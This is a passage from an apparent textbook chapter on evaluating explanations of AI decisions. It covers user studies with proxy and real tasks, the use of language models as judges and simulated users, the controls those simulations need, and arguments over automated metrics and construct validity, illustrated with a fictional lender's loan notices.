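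Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but practice may also have contributed, because the students answered the same questions twice and, in the forward test, studied the same examples twice. A second group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice helped.

The same kind of test works for explanations that language models write about their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

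The explanations raised people's average confidence in the predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

The gain also depended on who or what wrote the follow-up questions, and how. Accuracy rose by 6 points with questions that added background facts but fell by 2 points with questions written by GPT-3.5. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that people could apply to the follow-up, but they could also mislead. After reading GPT-4's explanation, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant switched from a correct prediction to wrongly predicting that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

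### Decisions with AI advice

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily use the model well. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people predicted the clear two-feature model best, but seeing how it worked didn't help them notice its worst mistake. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation improves decisions therefore need to have participants make decisions.

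In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked 102 online workers to decide whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. Some workers got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One group of these workers saw only the recommendations, while another also saw explanations. For each person in the explanation group, the explanations showed four similar meals in one half of the task and listed the main ingredients in the other.

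| What participants saw | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The meal only | 18 | 46% |
| The AI's recommendation | 19 | 68% |
| The recommendation and an explanation | 65 | 74% |

These results show why a study needs a control group that gets recommendations without explanations. If the researchers had compared only the first and last groups, they could have credited explainable AI with the whole 28-point improvement. Including the middle group shows that 22 of those points came from the recommendation and 6 from the explanations (*p* = 0.02).

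Someone who accepted every AI recommendation without looking at the meal would have been right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than the AI alone. The explanations helped mainly by bringing people's accuracy closer to the AI's.

A placebic group, like the one Shymanski and colleagues used, would show how much of the 6-point gain came from the explanations' content.

### When the designs disagree

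Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether a cheaper study would produce the same results. They showed the same meals to another 183 workers, told them the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task because in real use people would judge the meal rather than predict the AI's decision.

| | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Judging the meal: similar meals | Judging the meal: ingredients |
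|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people predicted the AI's decisions. They preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, but were equally accurate with both explanations. In the real task, people made their own decisions, and they preferred and trusted the explanation that showed ingredients. Their overall accuracy was similar with both explanations, but they were much better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals (*p* = 0.01).

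Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this, 11 people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Thinking aloud is a standard way to test software, but it can change the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

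A developer who relied on the proxy task's ratings would have picked the explanation that showed similar meals, which was better for catching mistakes. With only two explanations to choose from, that may have been luck. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal in preferences is probably real for this task. But the experiments covered only one topic and one simulated AI, so they show that proxy tasks sometimes mislead but not how often.

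Preferences can also be a poor guide when people check a language model's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. They used maths, factual and logic problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through class announcements had to say whether each solution contained an error, and where. A false alarm means reporting an error in correct reasoning.

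| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

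The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, had a false alarm rate of 19.2%, more than twice the 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning. But these rates are based on very few answers. Each person checked one problem, once in each format, so no format had more than 50 judgments. The 19.2% works out to 5 false alarms in 26, and the 7.7% is probably 2 in 26. The difference in popularity is also small, at 13 people against 11.

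The gap in locating errors is more convincing (95.5% against 57.1%), but the study's design may have affected it too. Everyone saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had already read a correct version could find the planted error by comparing the two.

Some ratings did favor the right format. Participants found plain reasoning the easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on it, and they also raised the fewest false alarms and located the most errors with it. But more specific questions don't reliably identify the best format. At the end of the study, participants most often chose plain reasoning as the best format for detecting errors (16 of 50), but they most often chose the series of subproblems for critical evaluation (also 16), although that format produced the most false alarms. In the meal experiment, people's trust ratings were as misleading as their preferences.

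### Trials in the real application

The most realistic tests use professionals, real cases and a model already in service. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes one at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Three experienced fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that the company's model had found hard to classify. They worked first with only the transaction data, then with the model's risk score as well, and finally with an explanation that listed six features. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

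| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments flagged | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the gain was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate in the data-only stage, when they had no help from the model. Without that stage for comparison, the explanations would have looked like a promising improvement.

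This conclusion is tentative because the loss of accuracy from adding the score was significant only at the researchers' 10% threshold, not at the usual 5% (*p* = 0.08). The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences.

The ranking also depends on how common fraud is. The researchers chose a sample in which about half the payments were fraudulent. If one in ten had been fraudulent, and the analysts had made errors at the same rates on fraudulent and legitimate payments, they would have been right 79% of the time with the data alone, 81% with TreeInterpreter, 82% with SHAP and 84% with LIME. Explanations would then look helpful, because analysts flagged fewer legitimate payments when they had them. Accuracy also treats a missed fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad, which few retailers would. An evaluator should use the proportion of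 fraud found in the real job and weight each type of error by the harm it does there.

The analysts' opinions were again unreliable. They rated TreeInterpreter most positively, although its accuracy was the lowest of the three, by a margin that could be due to chance. They were least likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster, and it was indeed the slowest. The researchers suspect that repetition also made LIME unpopular, because one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

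A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), tested the same three methods with three professional analysts. The researchers kept the data-only and score-only conditions and planned a comparison with explanations from an ad-hoc method, which they expected to do worse. The ad-hoc explanations serve as a kind of placebo. If analysts did equally well with them, the more sophisticated calculations would be adding nothing useful.

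In some jobs, a person's main task is to predict what a model will do. Someone supervising a self-driving car needs to know when it is about to make a mistake. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes for no obvious reason and blocks an emergency vehicle. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional studied this problem in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their system, CW-Net, explains the driving model's decisions using concepts people can understand. Motional lists the study as a 2026 paper in *Nature*.

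In the study, explanations improved people's mental models of the car. The objection to proxy tasks is much weaker here, because anticipating the car's behaviour is part of a supervisor's job. But a good mental model helps prevent a collision only if the person reacts in time, so the most informative test would be whether supervisors take over when they should, and only then.

### Common faults

Many studies recruit whoever is easiest to reach. Hase and Bansal needed students with some technical training because their explanations involved probabilities, so their results are weak evidence of how loan applicants would cope with the same explanations. Screening can also make a sample less representative. Buçinca and colleagues removed careless participants by excluding people who failed simple questions, such as what colour the sky is. But a test of reasoning ability would exclude people who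 struggle with explanations, and our lender has to write to them too.

Too few participants is just as common a problem. Suppose 20% of applicants notice an error in their record when they get our lender's current notice, and 30% would notice it with a new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the lender needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

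people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions. That is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. With only 50 people in each group, the study would detect the improvement about one time in five, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the new notice doesn't help.

Asking each person more questions helps less than it seems to, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each of *n* people makes *m* judgments and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person, the study has the information of about

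*nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent judgments. Suppose 30 loan officers each review 20 applications with the same version of an explanation, and ρ is 0.1. Their 600 judgments are worth about 207 independent ones. In the fraud study, hundreds of transactions gave a fairly precise picture of three analysts, but three people can't represent the whole profession.

Vague questions are the easiest fault to fix. When participants are asked only which of two explanations is "better", some may choose the clearer one and others the shorter or more persuasive one, and the researcher can't tell which quality they were judging. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review which found that usefulness and satisfaction were the most common measures in studies of transparency, trust and debugging. They also cite an argument that researchers should measure how well people and AI perform together, because neither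 subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models predict this well.

Our lender could instead give volunteers the notice and a fictional applicant's bank records, which show two missed payments where the notice lists three. The lender would ask, "Is anything in this notice wrong, and what would you do about it?" Volunteers can answer incorrectly even if they were satisfied with the notice.

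## Replacing people with language models

To compare two versions of its notice, our lender might need about 290 people for each. A language model can do the same task hundreds of times without anyone recruiting or paying participants, so researchers have begun to use models in place of people, as judges or simulated users.

A language-model judge rates explanations. The evaluator writes a prompt that describes the AI's decision, includes the explanation and asks for scores on several criteria, often from the viewpoint of a particular kind of reader. Our lender could ask the judge to rate, from 1 to 7, how clear the notice would be to an applicant with no financial training.

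A simulated user is a language model that does the participant's task. The evaluator gives the model whatever a participant would see, including any training examples, and asks for a prediction or decision. They repeat this many times with each explanation and with no explanation, then compare the average results. Our lender could give the model the notice and the fictional bank records, then count how often it reports the missed payment that appears only in the notice.

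The lender can mark those reports right or wrong. But a judge's scores are only opinions, and real people's opinions of explanations often did not match how much the explanations helped them.

### Earlier simulations

The first simulated participants were small machine-learning models rather than language models. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained one for each type of explanation. They paired the information a participant would see with the correct answer, trained each model on some of these pairs and tested it on others.

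In one task, participants predicted whether increasing a feature would increase a model's output. Simulated participants were right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% with no explanation. Real participants, 20 per group, were right 69.4%, 41.4% and 48.6% of the time. Both did best with LIME, but simulated participants did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while real participants did slightly worse. A high score in the simulation shows that an explanation contains the answer, but people may still fail to find it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise ignoring small differences and using the simulation to choose which explanations to test with people.

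*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of causal and counterfactual explanations with seven language models in place of people. The original participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted an app's decisions about drivers' alcohol levels or the safety of chemicals, and said how confident they were. The models' answers led to most of the same conclusions, but the results varied with the choice of model and with whether it had access to its earlier answers.

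Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also distinguish between a language model giving the same ratings as people and reaching the same conclusion about which explanation is better. An evaluator who only wants to choose an explanation needs only the conclusion to match.

### Language-model judges

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a judge. It used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five methods: SHAP; LIME; DiCE, which generates counterfactuals; partial dependence plots, which show how a model's output changes with one feature; and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled.

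Each prompt began with one of four personas: a developer debugging the model, a data scientist checking its reliability, a manager making decisions, or an end user with no technical background. It then gave the context, the explanation and eight questions. GPT-5.4 answered each question with a score from 1 to 7 and a one-sentence reason.

| Dimension | What the judge rates | Average score | Highest-rated method |
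|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How intuitive the explanation is | 5.03 | Permutation importance |
| Clarity | How clear the presentation is | 5.70 | DiCE |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 | SHAP |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps the reader trust the model the right amount | 3.77 | Permutation importance |
| Actionability | Whether it helps the reader take the right next step | 2.89 | DiCE |
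| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 | SHAP |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 | SHAP |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 | Permutation importance |

No method scored highest on every dimension. The end-user persona generally gave the lowest scores. Its average score for simplicity, for example, was 1.84 points below the developer persona's.

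To compare these ratings with people's, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 online participants to rate explanations of predictions about one phone company customer. The comparison covered the four text-only explanations, each rated on eight dimensions, which gave 32 pairs of average human and GPT-5.4 ratings. The rank correlation between them was 0.693.

That looks like strong agreement, but much of it could come from differences between the dimensions. Both people and GPT-5.4 might give high scores for clarity and low scores for actionability, whichever explanation they see. Suppose people and a judge rate our lender's notice and table like this:

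| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Table, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Notice, actionability | 3 | 2 |
| Table, actionability | 2 | 3 |

The rank correlation is 0.6, even though the judge prefers the wrong explanation on both dimensions.

Correlations within each dimension avoid this problem. They ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, through 0.39 for clarity, to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 almost reversed people's ranking. However, each correlation is based on only four explanations. A random ranking of four explanations would match people's ranking one time in 24, so a perfect correlation on one dimension is weak evidence of agreement, and the actionability result could also be due to chance.

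The human test doesn't validate the personas either, because Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the GPT-5.4 ratings over all four personas before comparing them with human ratings. The end-user persona's low scores may reflect what GPT-5.4 associates with non-technical readers, and real non-technical readers might respond differently.

Faithfulness is even harder for a judge to rate, because the judge can't run the model being explained. If our lender swapped the contributions of missed payments and income in its table, a judge who saw only the table couldn't tell. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME were almost unrelated to the results of an incremental deletion test (correlation −0.13). The ratings correlated strongly with stability (0.75 for ranking stability), but this may partly reflect a general difference between the methods, since SHAP was both more stable and rated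 more faithful. The prompts also named the explanation method and the type of model, so the ratings could reflect their reputations.

Using a different model as the judge may also change which explanations score best. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same text explanations, its scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.80 for simplicity but only 0.54 for actionability and 0.39 for task adequacy.

Some evaluations combine a judge with a simulated user. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) had language models play six personas, including a business strategist and a "data skeptic", who questioned an explanation chatbot for up to three turns. A separate model then scored each conversation on seven criteria. Average scores for correctness ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5, but nobody compared them with human ratings. Kalo and colleagues suggest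 checking whether such scores predict how well the explanations work in real applications.

### Simulated users in five studies

Kenny and colleagues tested simulated users much more broadly. They adapted five studies with people to run on 14 language models, then used rank correlation to measure how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched the human ranking.

| Study | Task | Result with people | Average correlation |
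|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Say how likely you are to see a recommended film | An order for six explanations, with one tie | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learn from examples about blood alcohol, then judge new cases | Counterfactuals beat causal explanations, which beat examples alone | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predict whether someone earns over $50,000 | AI advice with similar cases beat no advice, which beat advice with feature attributions | 0.67 |
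| Model improvement | Edit the training data of a diabetes model to make it more accurate | Information about both data and model beat data alone, which beat model alone | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Rate your willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | Willingness tended to fall as plans required larger changes | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst, at 0.31. Newer or larger models weren't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61.

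The simulated users' tasks differed somewhat from the originals. In the teaching study, for example, the formula for blood alcohol is widely known, so a language model could answer correctly without learning anything from the explanations. Kenny and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with an invented rule and named the features x1 to x5.

### When the human ranking survives

Kenny and colleagues explain how a language model can give inaccurate ratings and still rank explanations correctly. Suppose people's average rating of explanation A is *h*ᴬ, and the model's average is too high or too low by an error *e*ᴬ. If people prefer A to B, the model is certain to rank them the same way when

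|*e*ᴬ − *e*ᴮ| < *h*ᴬ − *h*ᴮ.

In words, the difference between the model's two errors must be smaller than the gap between the human averages. Suppose the errors are −1.5 for A and −1.0 for B:

| Human averages (A and B) | Gap | Model averages (A and B) | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 and 3.0 | Yes |
| 4.3 and 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 and 3.0 | No |

An error that applies equally to both explanations cancels out. Even a large difference between the errors leaves the order correct if it favours the explanation people prefer. If the errors were swapped, the model would rate the second pair 3.3 and 2.5, which is the right order but makes A's lead much too large.

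A language model's errors can differ between explanations if some feature affects its scores more than people's. In *XAI-Arena*, for instance, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores on every dimension when a text explanation came with a plot. If plots raise people's scores less, GPT-5.4's errors would favour explanations with plots.

An evaluator can't check the condition in advance, because the errors and the gap between the human averages are unknown until people have taken part. Kenny and colleagues therefore looked at 26 pairs of explanations from four of the studies. More of the 14 models tended to rank a pair correctly when the relative difference between its human averages was larger (a correlation of 0.54). This supports the theory, but 14 of the 26 pairs come from the film study, and many pairs share an explanation.

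If the pattern holds, simulated users are most reliable where studies with people need the fewest participants. Our lender would need about 290 people per notice to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of applicants who spot an error, but only about 36 to detect a rise from 20% to 50%. It would most like to avoid recruiting people when it expects a small difference, but that is also when a simulation is most likely to pick the wrong notice.

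### How strong the evidence is

Three of the five studies (teaching, reliance and model improvement) compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random ranking is perfect one time in six and has a positive correlation half the time. Across these studies, the 14 models produced 42 rankings. Eighteen were perfect (7 expected by chance), and only 3 had a negative correlation (21 expected by chance).

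The models therefore did clearly better than random guessing. But language models learn from similar text and may make similar choices, so 42 rankings from three studies are much weaker evidence than 42 independent tests.

A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee that the model picks the best explanation. With three conditions and no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model has swapped two neighbours in the ranking. It still picks the best explanation if they are the bottom two, but not if they are the top two.

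The human rankings aren't certain either. In the teaching study, people were 63.6% accurate with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with examples alone. A repeat of the study could easily produce a different order, but Kenny and colleagues treat the published order as fixed.

The control group in the reliance study got no AI advice, so comparing it with the other groups mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, most of the improvement came from the advice alone. A simulated user could therefore match the order of the human results by responding to the advice and ignoring the explanation.

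The recourse result is the hardest to interpret. The original materials weren't available, so Kenny and colleagues generated 200 new plans for 39 rejected applicants from a German credit dataset. They couldn't compare the models' willingness ratings with people's ratings of the same plans, so they correlated the models' ratings with each plan's distance, the size of the changes it required.

A model whose answers correlate more strongly with distance may not imitate people better, because distance was only moderately related to people's willingness to act in Tominaga and colleagues' study. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored highest on recourse, at 0.76, but a model whose answers depended on distance more than people's do would also score high. The low average of 0.51 isn't clear evidence that simulated users are worse at recourse, and the test can't show whether they would prefer the same plans as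 real applicants. Without the recourse study, the overall average would be 0.68.

The models' reasons provide some indirect evidence. Kenny and colleagues took 13 comments from Tominaga and colleagues' participants, such as one person's remark that they could start on a plan right away, and looked for similar reasons in 30 responses from each model. Willingness ratings clearly tended to be higher in responses that described a plan as feasible (in 10 of the 14 models) and lower in those that complained of disproportionate effort (in 11). However, another language model labelled the reasons, and 13 comments can't show how common each reason is among people.

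### More runs and less variety

Running a simulation more often makes its result more stable but not more accurate, because a model that systematically overrates one explanation will keep overrating it in further runs. On average, 100 runs reproduced 93.4% of the comparisons in the models' own full results, and 300 runs reproduced 96.7%.

Running a model repeatedly also doesn't reproduce the differences between people. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared 120 AI-generated respondents with 604 professionals on a survey question about what to call a kind of design work. Both groups favoured terms related to "UX" (user experience), which 84% of the AI-generated respondents and about 70% of the professionals used. The AI-generated respondents also gave far fewer distinct answers.

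The survey wasn't about explanations, but a similar loss of variety would matter for our lender. If half of its applicants can't afford a repayment plan and the simulated applicants all resemble the other half, the plan will look much more useful than it is.

### High scores without explanations

A simulated user can also do well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using the automated forward simulatability test that Poché and others had introduced in *ConSim* (2025).

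The language model first gets a description of a classification task, such as working out someone's profession from a short biography. It then sees 20 texts with a classifier's predictions and, in some versions, explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, and its score is the share of predictions that match. The researchers select the texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. A language model that always gave the correct profession would therefore score about 0.5.

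On several datasets, simulated users scored above 0.7 when they saw only the task description and the names of the classes. To reach 0.7, a simulated user that matched all the classifier's correct answers would also have to match 40% of its mistakes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The language model had seen none of the classifier's predictions, so it must have made many of the same mistakes independently. Some of the texts may have been ambiguous or mislabeled.

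Adding explanations changed the scores little. Poché and colleagues tried feature attributions, written rationales and concept explanations, which use lists of related words to describe patterns inside the classifier. Explanations raised the scores slightly with three of the four language models tested and lowered them with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

The content of the explanations often made little difference either. One method described an important concept for the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" to describe a concept that counted against the class. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, simulated users averaged 0.712 with both methods.

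Poché and colleagues suggest that the language models mostly solve the classification task themselves and make little use of information about how the classifier behaves. Explanations helped most when the task was difficult, such as telling anger from annoyance. Instructing the models to copy the classifier, even when their own answers differed, generally lowered their scores. These findings fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because the explanations may have contained little useful information.

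Kenny and colleagues had a similar problem. They had also planned to use a biography task in their reliance study, but the language models did so well without help that explanations could improve the results only slightly. They moved that task to an appendix, which may have raised the average they report for reliance.

### Hidden labels and how explanations leak them

Hiding the class names is one way to stop a language model from solving the task directly. In the anonymised version of the test, "dentist" becomes "Class_6", so the model has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations.

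This creates a new way to cheat. Poché and colleagues invented an "explanation" that only names the hidden class, for example by telling the simulated user that Class_6 is associated with "dentist". It reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method in the anonymised tests. Removing the word "dentist" wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words such as "teeth" could also give the label away.

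The same thing could happen to our lender. If it replaced "approved" and "declined" with "Class 0" and "Class 1", the sentence "Class 1 means declined" might help a simulated user more than a list of the true reasons, because the language model could then use its general knowledge about who usually gets a loan.

The language models that Poché and colleagues tested had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use step-by-step reasoning. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they are also better at solving the task without explanations.

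### Controls for simulated users

Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include a large share of cases that the classifier gets wrong, so that giving the correct answer isn't enough.
- Include a baseline that leaks the labels. If it wins, the test is rewarding something other than a good explanation.
- Use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
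- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance.
- Use new or difficult tasks that the models can't easily solve from what they learned in training.

Kenny and colleagues add that evaluators should average results over several wordings of the prompt. In one check with GPT-5 mini, small changes in wording altered the most common answer in only 2 of 150 cases, but the effect could be larger with other models or tasks. They recommend simulated users mainly for comparing very different kinds of explanation, and suggest piloting the most promising kinds with people.

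Our lender could invent a scoring rule that defies common sense, such as one that deducts points for a higher income. A simulated user that relied on general knowledge would often predict the wrong decision. The lender could then compare the user's predictions with no explanation, with a true explanation of the invented rule, and with an equally long explanation of a different rule. If only the true explanation improves the predictions, the simulated user is probably using the information in it.

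## Deciding when automated scores are enough

Simulated users can fail in ways that only a study with people reveals, so an evaluator still has to decide when a computed score is enough and when to recruit participants. Some researchers trust computed scores more than people's judgments, while others think a score means little until people have confirmed it. A third group doubts that explanations have any general quality to measure.

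### The case for automated scores

Nauta and colleagues collect the main arguments for evaluating explanations without human participants. One, from Ancona and others, is that participants favour simple explanations close to their own expectations, so testing with people penalises methods that reflect the model more accurately. If our lender's model deducted points for applications made after midnight, volunteers might well prefer a notice that didn't mention this.

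People's judgments also mix errors in the explanation with errors in the model, as plausibility scores do. Dembinsky and colleagues add that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. Leavitt and Morcos, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, want researchers to state specific, falsifiable hypotheses and to test the explanation method separately from the model. For our lender, one such hypothesis is that replacing the two features named in the notice raises the applicant's score more than replacing any other two. A program can check all 15 pairs without relying on human judgment.

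Other arguments are practical. Studies take time and money, and the participants may lack the necessary knowledge. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of people who know little about dogs, who may prefer a heat map for a bullmastiff that shows features all dogs share to one that shows what is distinctive about the breed. Results also vary between groups of participants, and few researchers repeat each other's studies. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, more than any study could cover. Greenberg and Buxton also warn that testing a design with users too early can kill creative ideas or promote poor ones.

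The arguments about bias apply mainly to ratings. If participants instead have to predict the model's output, an attractive but false explanation will tend to lower their scores. Such tests can also be fairly cheap. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Each participant saw only one method, so other researchers can test a new method later and compare it with the published results. But $50 paid for only about 30 online workers, which is too few to detect a modest improvement, and online workers are no substitute for professionals.

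Greenberg and Buxton's warning justifies delaying a study, but not skipping it. The number of possible explanations is a harder problem because nobody can test thousands of versions with people. Developers need metrics at least to narrow them down.

### The case for testing with people

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of explanations. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar, summarises a talk in which Simone Stumpf described the field's aims in 2016. Researchers wanted to explain a decision, increase people's understanding of the AI, and help users without AI expertise trust it appropriately. The last two aims involve changes in a person, so a calculation on the explanation alone can't show that the explanation has achieved them.

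Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed proxies mainly for kinds of explanation that people have already tested. According to Nauta and colleagues, Miller and colleagues accept proxies as valid, particularly early in development, but want more intensive studies with people for work meant to have a real-world effect.

Defenders of metrics can reply that many claims aren't about readers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't confirm that an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Readers can only show whether more faithful explanations help them.

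Supporters of automated scores are right that a program can better check whether an explanation matches the model, and supporters of human evaluation are right that people can better judge whether it helps them. They still disagree about whether a good automated score predicts that an explanation will help people.

### Quality for a purpose

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), Freiesleben and König criticise researchers who present an explanation method as mathematics with no practical justification. A method may serve several purposes, but they want its inventors to name at least one and show, or at least clearly motivate, how the method serves it. They anticipate the objection that science seeks knowledge for its own sake, and reply that explainability has no widely accepted definition, so a purpose is the only way to connect these techniques with the real world. *A Unified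 Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* likewise argues that universal metrics are unreasonable when methods serve different goals.

One reply is that some requirements are common to many purposes. An auditor, a loan officer and an applicant want different things from our lender, but a table that swapped the contributions of income and missed payments would mislead all three. Naming a purpose also doesn't measure how well an explanation serves it. If the purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records, the lender still has to count the errors they find.

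*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a practical way to combine these positions. Researchers first check faithfulness with a metric that suits the kind of explanation, then test whether the explanation helps with a stated use. They can use the second result to decide whether to use the metric in future studies.

### Construct validity

Psychologists can't measure anxiety directly, so they check whether a questionnaire has construct validity, meaning that it measures the idea it is supposed to measure. An evaluator can check an explanation metric in the same way, by testing whether it covers the idea, agrees with other measures of it and predicts what it should.

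Deletion tests handle coverage poorly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that widely used metrics of this kind mix faithfulness, compactness and completeness. Suppose another applicant loses four points on each of six features. Even a perfect explanation will produce a slowly rising deletion curve, because no single feature matters much. An evaluator who compared this curve with our applicant's might wrongly conclude that the explanation was less faithful.

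Agreement between metrics is often poor too, as the conflicting faithfulness tests described earlier show. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from the M4 benchmark. Even strong agreement wouldn't show that the metrics are valid, because two metrics can share a flaw. For example, Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that deletion tests favour explanation methods that use the same replacement values as the test.

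To check prediction, the evaluator correlates the metric with a human result, such as the share of people who find an error. Unreliable measurements weaken this correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*ₘ × *r*ₕ),

where *r*ₘ is the reliability of the metric and *r*ₕ that of the human results, both between 0 and 1. If the metric is perfectly repeatable but the human results have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the metric is poor or that the study had too few participants per explanation.

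Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, found little evidence on how computed properties relate to an explanation's suitability in real situations. They adapt a framework for recommender systems that separates an explanation's properties from how users perceive them and from the resulting experience. These distinctions can help locate a failure. If our lender shortens its notice and applicants still miss errors, they may have found the new version no easier to read, or easier but missing details they needed.

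### Five notices

Suppose our lender writes five versions of its notice and ranks them with a completeness metric. It then gives each version to a group of volunteers and ranks the versions again by how many volunteers find the mistaken missed payment.

| Notice | Rank by metric | Rank by volunteers | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
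| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, and with *n* notices the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

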